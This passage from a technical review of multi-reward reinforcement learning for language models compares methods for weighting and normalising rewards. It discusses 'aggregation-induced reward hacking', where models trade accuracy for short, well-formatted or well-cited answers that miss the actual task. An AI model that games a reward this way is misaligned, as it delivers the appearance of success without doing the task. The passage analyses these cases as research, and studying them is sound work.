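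| PPO, equal weights | 54.34 | 53.47 | 55.76 |

Doubling the accuracy weight recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Switching to GDPO at equal weights recovered more, and the model still learned most of the format and length requirements. PPO kept accuracy close to its starting level, but its length score didn't improve. Fixed equal weights alone were therefore not enough to cause the collapse.

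Large updates may have contributed to the loss of accuracy. Yuan and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times that of Liu and colleagues, so a shortcut found early could have become common in the model's outputs before the accuracy reward had much effect. They ran each configuration only once. Under equal weights, the accuracy of a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, rose from 8.49 to 15.87 as it learned the format, but this model had much less accuracy to lose.

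Models trained to answer questions from retrieved passages, with one reward for correctness and one for citations, learned a similar shortcut. In one example, the passages named the person the question asked for, Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never gave his name. With equal weights, Llama-3.1-8B's citation score on the ELI5 questions rose from 38.87 to 71.71, while its correctness score fell from 21.67 to 14.83. On ASQA, a set of questions with short factual answers, both scores rose.

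### Whether this is reward hacking

Yuan and colleagues call the problem "aggregation-induced reward hacking". Reward hacking usually means that a model scores higher on an imperfect measure of success while doing worse at the real task, for example by exploiting a bug in an answer checker. Here all the checkers worked, so the answers rewarded for being short were short, and wrong answers earned nothing for accuracy.

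The argument for the name is that the sum of the rewards is also an imperfect measure of success. The developers wanted a model that solves maths problems within certain limits, but the model got worse at this as the sum rose. On this view, equal weights are as much a flaw in the reward as a bug in a checker would be.

But hacking implies that the policy has found a good way to maximise the reward, and (0, 1, 1) isn't one, because a correct, short, well-formatted answer scores 3 instead of 2 under the same weights. The length limit didn't force a choice between accuracy and brevity on most problems either, since the software cut off every response at 3,000 tokens anyway. A policy that gives up solvable problems therefore fails to maximise the sum. GDPO was much more accurate with the same equal weights, which also suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from the path of training.

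The term "reward hacking" fits better when even the best policy the model could learn under the chosen weights is one the developer would reject. For example, if a model can't solve a problem within the length limit and length has the larger weight, better training would only make it produce short wrong answers more reliably, so the developer needs to change the reward. Changing how the model is trained can also fix shortcut lock-in. Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to adjust the weights during training, as a later section describes.

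### Planned schedules

A developer who knows in advance which behaviour will lag can plan to change the rewards during training. Qian and colleagues tested several schedules for doing this on tool calling. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models commonly gives correctness a larger reward scale than format, so that a model can't score well on layout alone. Shrinking the correctness reward to the same maximum as the format reward lowered accuracy for all three models that Qian and colleagues tested.

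A further experiment varied the rewards' relative scale during training so that the model could learn the simpler behaviour before the more complex one. A gradual change could help, but an abrupt switch between two stages hurt. The gradual change may have worked better because a sudden one alters every reward's effective weight from one batch to the next.

Another of their schedules changed a target instead of a weight. They added a reward for longer reasoning, equal to the length of the reasoning divided by a target of 512, up to a maximum of 1. In a second version, the target rose steadily from 512 to 1,024 during training. Neither version helped much on BFCL, and both did serious damage to the smallest model:

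| Model | No length reward | Fixed target | Rising target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46.20% | 33.23% | 28.51% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.98% | 48.89% | 48.24% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.10% | 44.98% | 43.15% |

The rising target made reasoning length grow more steadily, as intended, especially for Llama. Qian and colleagues conclude that this task doesn't need longer reasoning. With the fixed target, the 1.5B model recognised only 4.52% of cases where no available tool suited the request, down from 56.44% without the length reward.

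Schedules can also change how strictly a program scores a single reward. According to *MATCH* (2026), a method called Tool-Zero varies how strictly it scores the correctness of tool calls at different stages of training.

The usual plan is to add a length penalty only after an initial period of training. Moonshot AI trained Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model released in January 2025, without a length penalty at first because the penalty could slow early learning, and then applied a constant one for the rest of training. The delay gives the model time to become more accurate before it is penalized for length, which should reduce the risk of shortcuts like the one Yuan and colleagues found.

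It is hard to choose when to change the weights. A 1.5B model that almost never uses the required format needs a strong format reward early on, while a 3B model that already uses it a third of the time may not. A schedule tuned on one model can therefore be badly timed for another, even with the same task and rewards.

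## Rewards that rarely give a signal

If every response in a rollout group gets the same format score, the format reward contributes nothing to the update from that group, whatever its weight. How often this happens varies widely between rewards, and per-reward normalisation (GDPO) doesn't correct for this difference.

### Active groups and density

A reward is active in a group if it gives different scores to at least two responses. Its active-group density, d_k, is the share of groups in the batch in which it is active. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the same quantity for a single reward, and Zheng and colleagues measure it separately for each of several rewards.

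Suppose each of the G responses earns a 0-or-1 reward with probability p, independently of the others. The group is inactive if all of them succeed or all of them fail, so the chance that it is active is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 0.078 | 0.149 | 0.28 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.344 | 0.570 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 0.992 | nearly 1 |

With groups of four responses, a reward with a 50% success rate gives a signal 11 times as often as one with a 98% success rate, although the rates differ by less than a factor of two.

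The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Zheng and colleagues prove that using the average success rate across prompts overstates the density. If a model solves half the problems 98% of the time and the other half 2% of the time, its average success rate is 50%. For groups of four, the formula gives a density of 0.875 at that average, but the true density is 0.078.

Inactive groups are common. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applies the formula to the solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. With groups of eight, 44% would be all correct or all wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends logging the share of such groups from the first step, because learning can stop while the other training statistics still look normal.

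With several rewards, a developer needs to log each one separately. Discarding groups with identical total rewards doesn't ensure that every reward gives a signal, because a group passes the filter if correctness varies, even if all its responses have the same format score. A rare format reward can therefore give no signal in most of the remaining groups.

### Advantage energy

Zheng and colleagues measure how much signal a reward supplies to a whole batch by adding up its squared advantages over all B groups. They call the total the advantage energy:

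$$E_k=\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big(A_{k,i,j}\big)^2$$

Under per-reward normalisation this total depends only on the density. The variance of the reward in group i is the sum of the squared differences from the group mean, divided by G − 1. Each advantage is one of those differences divided by the standard deviation, so in an active group

$$\sum_{j=1}^{G}\big(A_{k,i,j}\big)^2=\frac{\sum_j\big(r_{k,i,j}-\text{mean}_i(r_k)\big)^2}{\sigma_{k,i}^2}=G-1$$

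An inactive group contributes zero. The reward is active in B·d_k groups, which gives

$$E_k=B\,d_k\,(G-1)$$

(This ignores the tiny constant in the denominator. If the variance is divided by G instead, each active group contributes G, and the energy is still proportional to the density.)

In a batch of 512 groups of four, a reward with a 50% success rate is active in about 448 groups and has an energy of 1,344. A reward with a 2% success rate is active in about 40 groups and has an energy of 119. The two rewards count equally in groups where both are active, but the first supplies about 11 times as much energy over the whole batch. GDPO's last step divides every advantage by the same number, so it does not change this ratio.

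Zheng and colleagues found such a gap in their mathematics runs. At step 40, the length reward's energy before any correction was 31% to 46% of the correctness reward's, depending on the model. Later in training, this ratio fell below 4%.

### Why a reward is rarely active

A reward may be inactive because responses seldom satisfy it, as with the format reward early in training for tool calling. For Zheng and colleagues' 1.5B model, an early batch of 512 groups contains about five well-formatted responses, so the reward can be active in at most about five groups. As the success rate rises, the reward is active more often, so learning speeds up once it has begun.

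A saturated reward also has low density, because responses seldom violate it. Every improvement leaves fewer groups to learn from, so learning slows. The length-limit reward in mathematics saturates within a few dozen steps.

Safety training can start with a reward that rarely gives a signal. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the training prompt already told the model to behave safely, so a harmful request could draw eight refusals that all scored 1, leaving GRPO no differences to learn from. GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but began to learn after the set grew to 1,000. Groups with identical scores are a plausible explanation for the initial failure, but the paper doesn't report how many there were.

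When a reward is saturated, there is little left to gain, so low density isn't necessarily a fault. Strengthening its signal means pushing harder to fix the last 2% of responses. That may be worth a lot if those responses are dangerous, and very little if they are slightly over a length limit.

Finally, a reward may apply to only a small share of the prompts. If only 8% of prompts call for citations and the citation score is constant on the rest, its density can't exceed 0.08, even if the model cites properly half the time when asked. Larger groups can't raise this limit, so the developer has to sample the relevant prompts more often.

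Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, dealt with a similar problem when they trained one 3B model on number puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC, a set of pattern puzzles. Groups whose answers all got the same score were much more common on ARC than on the logic puzzles, so ARC contributed less to the update than its share of the prompts would suggest. Discarding those groups made the imbalance permanent, because their replacements came mostly from the other tasks.

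Their sampler therefore draws extra prompts from the tasks that lose the most groups to filtering, until the remaining groups match the intended proportions. The sampler and a rule that shifts weight towards lagging tasks together raised accuracy on the worst task by 16 to 28 points over GRPO and by 6 points over DAPO, which resamples without regard to task.

### When no group is active

If a reward's density is zero, its advantages are all zero, so changing its weight has no effect. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied this case with a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its arms. On graphs with ten arms of ten nodes each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never found a correct path.

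The model never succeeded at the task, whether it was trained with Dr. GRPO or with any of three methods meant to get more out of rare rewards. One of the three, VinePPO, has the model continue from each reasoning step and scores the step by how much it changes the chance of success. No continuation ever succeeded, so every step got the same score.

The model learned to solve the large graphs, with no change to the algorithm, when half the training graphs were easier ones with five arms of five nodes. But the easier graphs have to require the same skill as the large ones. With two arms of five nodes, the model learned to check two branches and then commit to an answer, and with five arms of two nodes it learned to look the answer up in a single step. Neither strategy works on the large graphs, and the model solved none of them.

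Partial credit can also create differences between responses. In one experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model produced the target behaviour 10.0% of the time after training on a sparse reward and 48.8% after training on a denser one. In another, the base model stayed at 0% with either reward, while a version first given supervised fine-tuning reached 100% with either. A version fine-tuned differently also stayed at 0%, so fine-tuning helps only if it brings the model close enough to the behaviour. It can also lower the final accuracy, as fine-tuning before reinforcement learning did in Qian and colleagues' tool-calling runs.

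A teacher model can supply the examples during reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues point out that their student model gets a target from its teachers at every token, so it can learn the layout even from groups whose format scores are all 0. Once some of its responses succeed, the format reward starts to give a signal and can take over from the teachers. The format teacher itself first had to learn the layout by reinforcement learning, which worked because a few of its responses did earn the format reward.

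Larger groups help if the success rate is small but positive. At 2%, going from 4 to 16 responses per prompt raises the chance of an active group from 0.078 to 0.28. But if the developer uses fewer prompts to keep the batch at 2,048 responses, it still contains only about 41 successes.

### The correction in DARA

Zheng and colleagues propose Density-Aware Reward Aggregation (DARA) for rewards that are rare but not absent. It keeps GDPO's normalisation and multiplies each reward's advantages by a weight calculated from the current batch.

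Multiplying advantages by w_k multiplies their energy by w_k². To bring reward k up to the energy of the most active reward, whose density is d_max, the weight has to satisfy

$$w_k^2\,B\,d_k\,(G-1)=B\,d_{\max}\,(G-1)$$

so w_k = √(d_max/d_k). With groups of four and success rates of 50% and 2%, this is √(0.875/0.078) ≈ 3.4. DARA also sets an upper limit:

$$w_k=\min\!\left(w_{\max},\ \sqrt{\frac{d_{\max}}{d_k}}\right)$$

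The limit on the weights, w_max, keeps a few groups from dominating the update. In the mathematics runs it was 5, so the correction was complete only while the rarer reward was active at least 1/25 as often as the other. A reward with zero density gets a weight of 1.

Raising one reward's weight also reduces the influence of the others. If the two rewards are uncorrelated, the correction raises the total energy in the batch of 512 groups from 1,463 to 2,688, so the batch step divides by a standard deviation 1.36 times as large. As a result, the rare reward's advantages are about 2.5 times as large as under GDPO, and the common reward's are about 26% smaller.

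There are two variants. The symmetric one multiplies all of a reward's advantages by w_k, and the positive-only one multiplies just those above zero. The following group shows the difference, before the batch step, for a length reward with a weight of 3.4:

| Response | Correctness advantage | Length advantage | GDPO | Symmetric | Positive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, short | +0.87 | +0.50 | +1.37 | +2.57 | +2.57 |
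| Correct, long | +0.87 | −1.50 | −0.63 | −4.23 | −0.63 |
| Wrong, short (two of these) | −0.87 | +0.50 | −0.37 | +0.83 | +0.83 |

The symmetric variant penalizes the correct but long response almost seven times as heavily as GDPO does. Zheng and colleagues introduced the positive-only variant, which is their main method, to avoid this. However, both variants reinforce the two short wrong answers, which GDPO would have discouraged. Yuan and colleagues' model got stuck on short, wrong answers like these.

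Under the positive-only variant, a group's advantages no longer add up to zero, so the batch step subtracts a small constant from every response's advantage. If length were active in 8% of groups and those groups all looked like this one, the constant would be about 0.07, too small to change any sign in the table. The energies match exactly only under the symmetric variant. Under the positive-only variant, the energy of a rare reward lies between its GDPO level and the matched level.

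### Equal energy and equal progress

Zheng and colleagues support the energy measure with a proof about noise. Because the model samples its responses, each reward's contribution to the gradient fluctuates randomly around an average. The proof assumes that, apart from whatever all responses to a prompt share, their gradients vary by about the same amount and independently of one another. The variance of the fluctuation is then proportional to the advantage energy. Matching the energies therefore makes the rewards' contributions equally noisy, as long as no weight has reached its limit.

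The proof doesn't imply that the model will learn the two behaviours equally fast. A weight scales a reward's average and its fluctuation equally, so it doesn't change the reward's signal-to-noise ratio. If all active groups push the model in the same direction with the same force, their total push is proportional to the density, whereas the noise is proportional to the square root of the density. In the example with groups of four, the rare reward's push is 11 times weaker than the common one's under GDPO and still 3.4 times weaker under DARA. Equal pushes would require a weight of about 11 on the rare reward, which would then have 11 times as much energy as the common one.

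Active groups don't all push with the same force either. Bay and Yearick show that when k of G responses earn a 0-or-1 reward, the update from the group equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+-\bar s_-\big)$$

where the bracket is the difference between the average gradients of the successful and the failed responses. In a group of 16, the factor in front is 0.24 with one success and 0.5 with eight. The two groups have the same advantage energy, but the second moves the model about twice as far if the brackets are equally large.

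Zheng and colleagues prove that, for a 0-or-1 reward, an active group pushes on average towards a higher success rate on its own prompt. The pushes from different prompts can still conflict.

Experiments with single rewards confirm that activity is not enough for a model to learn well. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined 156 prompts on which models improved slowly. These prompts were active less often than prompts the models could learn (2.14 against 3.13 training steps per run), but 35 of them were active at least as often as the learnable ones. Prakash and Buvanesh also tried scoring reasoning steps with a second model that could solve the large graphs. About half the steps then had non-zero advantages, but the model being trained never solved a graph, and its responses often broke down into repeated characters.

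### Results on tool calling

Zheng and colleagues ran each method five times on tool calling. The median format reward reached 0.8 at step 14 or 15 with the two DARA variants, at step 19 with GDPO and at step 34 with GRPO. DARA was therefore four or five steps out of 100 ahead of GDPO.

By the end of training, the differences on the BFCL benchmark were small:

| Method | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: format | 3B: accuracy | 3B: format |
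|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward GRPO | 48.46% | 81.01% | 52.57% | 88.76% |
| GDPO | 50.37% | 97.11% | 53.66% | 96.57% |
| DARA, positive-only | 50.59% | 97.90% | 53.63% | 96.50% |
| DARA, symmetric | 51.17% | 97.55% | 54.15% | 97.22% |

Nearly all the variation in format comes from the Multi-Turn conversations. In the other two categories, every trained model used the correct format in more than 99% of cases. The DARA variants' earlier start is clearer at step 60, when both averaged 96% correct format on the 1.5B model and no other method exceeded 90.11%.

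It is unclear how strong the GDPO baseline is. Wang and colleagues' 1.5B model barely learned the format with GDPO on the same data, even though groups of eight should have made the format reward give a signal more often. The two teams used different test prompts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 88 points, so GDPO may learn the format quickly in some runs and barely at all in others.

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether a third reward would crowd out the format reward. It was 1 if the reasoning block had at most 16 words and 0 otherwise, and the untrained 1.5B model almost never earned it. They ran each method three times:

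| Method | Format, two rewards | Format, three rewards | Short reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward GRPO | 81.01% | 88.03% | 79.19% |
| GDPO | 97.11% | 94.39% | 97.96% |
| DARA, positive-only | 97.90% | 96.93% | 98.05% |
| DARA, symmetric | 97.55% | 97.43% | 98.72% |

GDPO's format score fell by 2.7 points and DARA's by at most 1, while accuracy was between 50% and 51% for all four methods. GRPO's format score rose, which crowding out can't explain. Responses without the proper reasoning tags also scored 0 for length, so the new length reward partly taught format too.

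### The group-size experiment

If density limits how fast a model learns the format, larger groups should speed up learning. Zheng and colleagues tested this with groups of 4, 8, 16 and 32, keeping the total at 2,048 responses per step, so the number of prompts fell from 512 to 64. As predicted, larger groups raised the density of the format reward, and the reward reached 0.8 earlier with every method. GDPO learned the format slowly and inconsistently with small groups but reliably with groups of 16 or 32. DARA reached 0.8 before GRPO and GDPO at every group size.

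The larger groups didn't contain more successes in total, so they must have helped by making each success count for more. A single success has an advantage of +1.5 in a group of 4, +3.75 in a group of 16 and about +5.5 in a group of 32. Larger groups also narrow the gap that DARA corrects. For success rates of 50% and 2%, DARA's weight falls from 3.4 with groups of 4 to 1.9 with groups of 16 and 1.4 with groups of 32. Group size changes both the density and the size of the advantages, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

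*Prism-GRPO* (2026) reports a similar result from a robotics experiment. Its method recovers a signal from groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. With 512 attempts per update, the method's advantage over ordinary training was largest with groups of 8 attempts and almost disappeared with groups of 32.

Larger groups take more computation if the number of prompts stays the same, and the returns diminish. In *Search-E1* (2026), which trained a model to answer questions with a search engine, cutting the group size from 5 to 3 lowered the score by 0.9 points, while raising it to 8 added only 0.1 points and took 46% more computation. Much larger groups can be worthwhile on harder tasks. On one content-moderation task in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the score rose from 0.17 with 8 responses per prompt to 0.65 with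 64, then fell to 0.55 with 128. Bay and Yearick calculate that getting 95% of the average update from a very large group takes 11 responses for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 69 for a prompt with a 5% success rate.

### Results on mathematics

In mathematics the rare signal comes late, when most responses already keep within 4,000 tokens. DARA makes little difference before then. On Qwen3-4B, GDPO and both DARA variants all had 80% of training responses within the limit by step 20. They separated at 99%:

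| Model | GDPO | DARA, positive-only | DARA, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | step 111 | step 66 | step 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | step 142 | step 56 | step 50 |

The gap was smaller on the benchmarks. The 7B model kept 95% of its answers within the limit from step 50 with DARA and from step 70 with GDPO.

The symmetric variant's speed came at the expense of accuracy. These are the benchmark averages at step 50:

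| Method | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: overlong | 4B: accuracy | 4B: overlong | 7B: accuracy | 7B: overlong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed-reward GRPO | 45.52% | 11.03% | 62.14% | 8.07% | 58.26% | 9.73% |
| GDPO | 44.12% | 8.66% | 60.82% | 7.64% | 57.45% | 6.82% |
| DARA, positive-only | 45.83% | 8.16% | 60.30% | 4.38% | 58.31% | 3.73% |
| DARA, symmetric | 44.43% | 5.18% | 58.76% | 1.69% | 55.96% | 1.09% |

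The symmetric variant always has the fewest overlong answers, but on the two larger models it is 1.5 to 2.1 points less accurate than GDPO. On the 7B model, this loss of accuracy cancels the benefit of shorter answers. The symmetric variant gives a correct answer within the limit 55.79% of the time, compared with 56.48% for GDPO and 57.83% for the positive-only variant. On the 4B model, plain GRPO does best on this combined measure, at 60.48%.

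By step 100, the 4B model's overlong answers had fallen below 2% with every method, but the symmetric variant was still the least accurate, at 60.48%, compared with 61.91% for GDPO, 62.17% for the positive-only variant and 62.99% for GRPO. Cutting overlong answers from 1.47% to 0.01% isn't worth losing 1.4 points of accuracy unless the length limit is strict.

These gaps are less certain than the tool-calling results, because the mathematics runs appear to use one random seed per configuration. The models also have at most 7 billion parameters, and programs compute both rewards exactly. A judge's continuous scores differ at least slightly within almost every group, so their density would be close to 1 even if the differences were noise.

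A fixed weight would be simpler than recalculating one for every batch. Zheng and colleagues tried this on the 1.5B model by setting the length weight to 5 throughout training:

| Variant | Weight | Accuracy | Overlong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | Adaptive | 48.03% | 4.21% |
| Positive-only | Fixed at 5 | 46.84% | 3.14% |
| Symmetric | Adaptive | 46.71% | 0.89% |
| Symmetric | Fixed at 5 | 45.97% | 0.87% |

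The fixed weight lost about a point of accuracy in each case. In the symmetric runs on the three models, the adaptive weight reached its limit of 5 between steps 48 and 62, so the two schemes were nearly the same late in training. The loss therefore probably comes from early in training, when the length reward is active in many groups and the extra weight is unnecessary. But the experiment tested only one fixed value, and a smaller one, such as 2 or 3, might have matched DARA.

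## Weights that change during training

DARA's density rule recalculates the weights for every batch. Several other methods also adjust the weights during training, but they use different measurements and differ in how they weight a reward that the model has nearly mastered.

### Gradients and the Pareto front

Lu and colleagues proposed two methods in September 2025. The first leaves the developer's weights alone and multiplies the whole weighted reward by a number that depends on whether the model has just reached a new trade-off. After every step, the training code tests the model on validation problems and computes the hypervolume, which is the volume of reward space covered by the best trade-offs found so far. With two rewards this is an area. A model that is correct 80% of the time and short 50% of the time covers 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. A later model that manages 70% on both adds 0.7 × 0.2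 = 0.14. If ΔHV is the growth, the multiplier for the next step is

$$0.5+1.5\tanh(\Delta\text{HV})$$

This gives 0.71 for the example and 0.5 after a step with no new trade-off.

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, using three sets of weights and three training algorithms. Compared with fixed weights, the method improved all three measures in four of the nine combinations. The largest gain in accuracy, from 83.2% to 85.0%, came with GRPO, where the multiplier should have no effect because it is the same for every response in the step and is cancelled when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Unless their version of GRPO omits that division, this gain is chance variation between runs, and the other gains, which are no larger, could be too.

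The second method does change the balance between rewards. It computes a separate gradient g_k for each reward and raises the weights of rewards whose gradients agree with the overall direction of the update. He and colleagues, who reimplemented it, describe an exponentiated-gradient rule, which in outline is

$$w_k\leftarrow\frac{w_k\exp\big(\eta\sum_l g_k\cdot g_l\big)}{\sum_m w_m\exp\big(\eta\sum_l g_m\cdot g_l\big)}$$

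where η sets how fast the weights move. A reward with no active groups has a zero gradient, so this rule gives it no help.

Lu and colleagues found better trade-offs on Qwen3-8B with this method than with any of three fixed weightings. But it slows training, because each reward needs its own forward and backward pass through the model. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs with two rewards, the average step time rose from 69 to 180 seconds on a 1.5B model and from 119 to 344 seconds on a 3B model. The methods below use only the scores, which the training code already has.

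### Spread within the group: DVAO

DVAO, by Jiang and colleagues, normalises each reward separately and then weights it by its spread within the group:

$$\tilde w_k=\frac{w_k\sigma_k}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l},\qquad A^{\text{DVAO}}_j=\sum_k\tilde w_k A_{k,j}$$

The idea is that a reward with a large spread carries a strong signal, while one that barely varies is mostly noise. But w_kσ_k is the effective weight that each reward already has in summed-reward GRPO. Substituting the identity from the section on raw rewards gives

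$$A^{\text{DVAO}}_j=\frac{\sigma_{\text{sum}}}{\sum_l w_l\sigma_l}\,A_j$$

where A_j is the ordinary summed-reward advantage. The fraction is the same for every response in the group. It is at most 1, because the spread of a sum can't exceed the sum of the spreads.

DVAO therefore ranks the responses in a group exactly as the plain sum does. Responses with equal totals still get equal advantages, and tripling a reward's range still triples its influence. Within a group, DVAO keeps the same balance between rewards as the plain sum, although Jiang and colleagues present it as a way to stop an easy reward from overwhelming a harder one.

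The change is in how much each group counts. The fraction is 1 if only one reward varies. For two rewards with equal effective weights it is √((1 + ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation, which gives 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 0.32 at a correlation of −0.8. In the tool-calling group used in earlier sections, where the only well-formatted response had a bad call, it is 0.73. Measured by squared advantages, that group now counts about half as much as one in which the responses tie on correctness and differ only in format. This favours the format reward in groups where no other reward varies.

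In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, DVAO beat the plain sum on both rewards every time:

| Task | Model | Plain sum: accuracy | Plain sum: format or length | DVAO: accuracy | DVAO: format or length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 3B | 51.02% | 60.48% | 56.66% | 76.65% |
| Tool calling | 7B | 58.38% | 76.42% | 63.00% | 79.21% |
| Mathematics | 4B | 38.99% | 96.39% | 42.19% | 99.91% |
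| Mathematics | 8B | 46.26% | 98.71% | 47.49% | 99.92% |

These are large gains for a method that only rescales whole groups, and each figure comes from one trained model. Jiang and colleagues warn that DVAO, like the plain sum, gives too much weight to a reward whose spread is mostly noise. They also warn that estimates of the spread may be unreliable in groups of four or fewer.

### Spread divided by the mean: SAW

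SAW, by He and colleagues, looks at the whole batch instead of one group. It measures each reward's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and sets the weights in proportion:

$$\text{CV}_k=\frac{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)}{\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)},\qquad w_k=K\,\frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

These weights multiply the normalised advantages in GDPO and the raw rewards in summed-reward GRPO, where the factor K makes no difference. The coefficient of variation doesn't depend on a reward's scale, so in the GRPO version SAW doesn't offset the larger range of the correctness reward in tool calling.

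The mean has to be positive, so SAW first shifts each reward until its lowest possible value is about zero. The correctness reward, which runs from −3 to 3, becomes a score from 0 to 6. This shift changes the coefficient, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A batch with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 has a coefficient of 1 before the shift and 0.25 after it.

He and colleagues motivate the rule with their GRPO runs on tool calling. The coefficient for correctness fell close to zero early on, while the one for format stayed high for much longer. Adding SAW made the format reward level off earlier and left the correctness curve almost unchanged. The effect on final scores was small:

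| Task | GRPO | GRPO + gradients | GRPO + SAW | GDPO | GDPO + gradients | GDPO + SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.41% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 33.93% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3B | 36.27% | 35.60% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.43% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5B (out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

(The gradient columns use Lu and colleagues' second method.)

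On tool calling, SAW raises GDPO's scores by 0.20 and 1.04 points, and GRPO's by 0.98 and 0.08. The gains of 0.20 and 0.08 are too small to mean much, because Montero and colleagues found that scores on this kind of task vary by about 0.4 points between training runs. SAW beats the gradient method in all six comparisons, but mostly by 0.1 or 0.2 points. The stronger argument for SAW is that it added less than 3% to the time per step.

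### Distance from the maximum: SA-MRPO

*Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* introduces SA-MRPO, which weights each reward by the room left for improvement. The saturation s_k is the batch average expressed as a fraction of the reward's possible range:

$$s_k=\frac{\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(r_k)-r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}},\qquad \tilde w_k=w_k(1-s_k)^{\gamma}$$

The method multiplies the normalised advantages by the adjusted weights, then normalises across the batch as GDPO does. With γ = 0, the method is GDPO. A larger γ more sharply reduces the weight of a reward the model has nearly mastered.

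The adjustment can change whether training encourages or discourages a response. Suppose 98% of responses in the batch are short enough and 50% are correct. In one group of four, two responses are short enough and one is correct. A short wrong response has advantages of +0.87 for length and −0.50 for correctness, so GDPO reinforces it. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.02 for length and 0.5 for correctness, so the weighted sum is about −0.23 and the update discourages the response. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* derives the value of γ at which the sign changes, which in this case is ln(0.87/0.50)/ln(0.5/0.02), or about 0.17.

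SA-MRPO improved correctness over GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on maths benchmarks, by up to 5% on AIME 2024. In experiments on adaptive reasoning, where a model should match its effort to the problem, it raised accuracy on all five benchmarks, by 3.8% on average. It also raised the pass rate on coding benchmarks by up to 2.3%. Most of the maths results come from one training run per configuration, and a 5% gain on AIME 2024 amounts to one or two problems.

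A reward can be far below its maximum even when the model can't improve it any further. If half the training problems are too hard for a small model, the correctness reward never gets near its maximum, and SA-MRPO keeps giving it extra weight after progress has stopped. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* acknowledges this limitation.

### Shortfall, volatility and progress: AMRP

AMRP, by Yuan and colleagues, is their remedy for shortcut lock-in, in which a model learns the easy rewards and neglects the hard one. It keeps a running mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k for every reward, along with the latest change in the mean, Δ_k. From these it computes three factors:

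$$S_k=\text{softplus}\big(c_s(\bar\mu-\mu_k)\big),\qquad V_k=1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k},\qquad P_k=\text{softplus}(-c_p\Delta_k)$$

Here μ̄ is the average of the running means over all K rewards, and softplus(x) = ln(1 + eˣ) is a smooth function that is always positive and rises with x. S_k is large for a reward that scores below the others, V_k for one that still varies a lot, and P_k for one that is stagnant or getting worse. The weight is their product, rescaled so that the weights average 1:

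$$w_k=K\,\frac{a_kS_kV_kP_k}{\sum_l a_lS_lV_lP_l}$$

The priors a_k are all 1 unless the developer wants to favour a reward. The main maths runs used λ = 1 and c_s = c_p = 5.

Yuan and colleagues compare AMRP with two versions of DRBO, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that uses a single statistic. The inverse version gives more weight to low-scoring rewards. The delta version gives more to those that have recently improved the most, the opposite of AMRP's progress factor. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B-Instruct over three maths benchmarks, with all weighting methods applied under GRPO:

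| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed, equal | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| DRBO, inverse | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP raises accuracy from 37.5% to 60.7%, but its average over the three criteria is the lowest of the trained models. That average weights format and accuracy equally, which few developers of a maths model would accept. A better argument for AMRP is that it is the only method in the table that improved on the untrained model on all three criteria.

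The 23-point gain is large mostly because fixed weights did so badly in this experiment. AMRP raised accuracy less when Yuan and colleagues replaced GRPO with GDPO (from 52.54% to 57.24%) or PPO (from 54.34% to 57.79%). On DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, where fixed weights had caused no collapse, accuracy rose from 15.87% to 18.60% with almost no loss in format or length. DRBO's delta version had the highest three-way average on Qwen but the lowest of any trained model on DeepSeek-Math, at 42.45 compared with 70.49 for fixed weights.

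The 60.7% figure is probably partly due to luck. Yuan and colleagues tried 11 other settings of AMRP's constants, which gave accuracies from 54.45% to 59.09%. The average was 57.4%, only 1.5 points above the untrained model.

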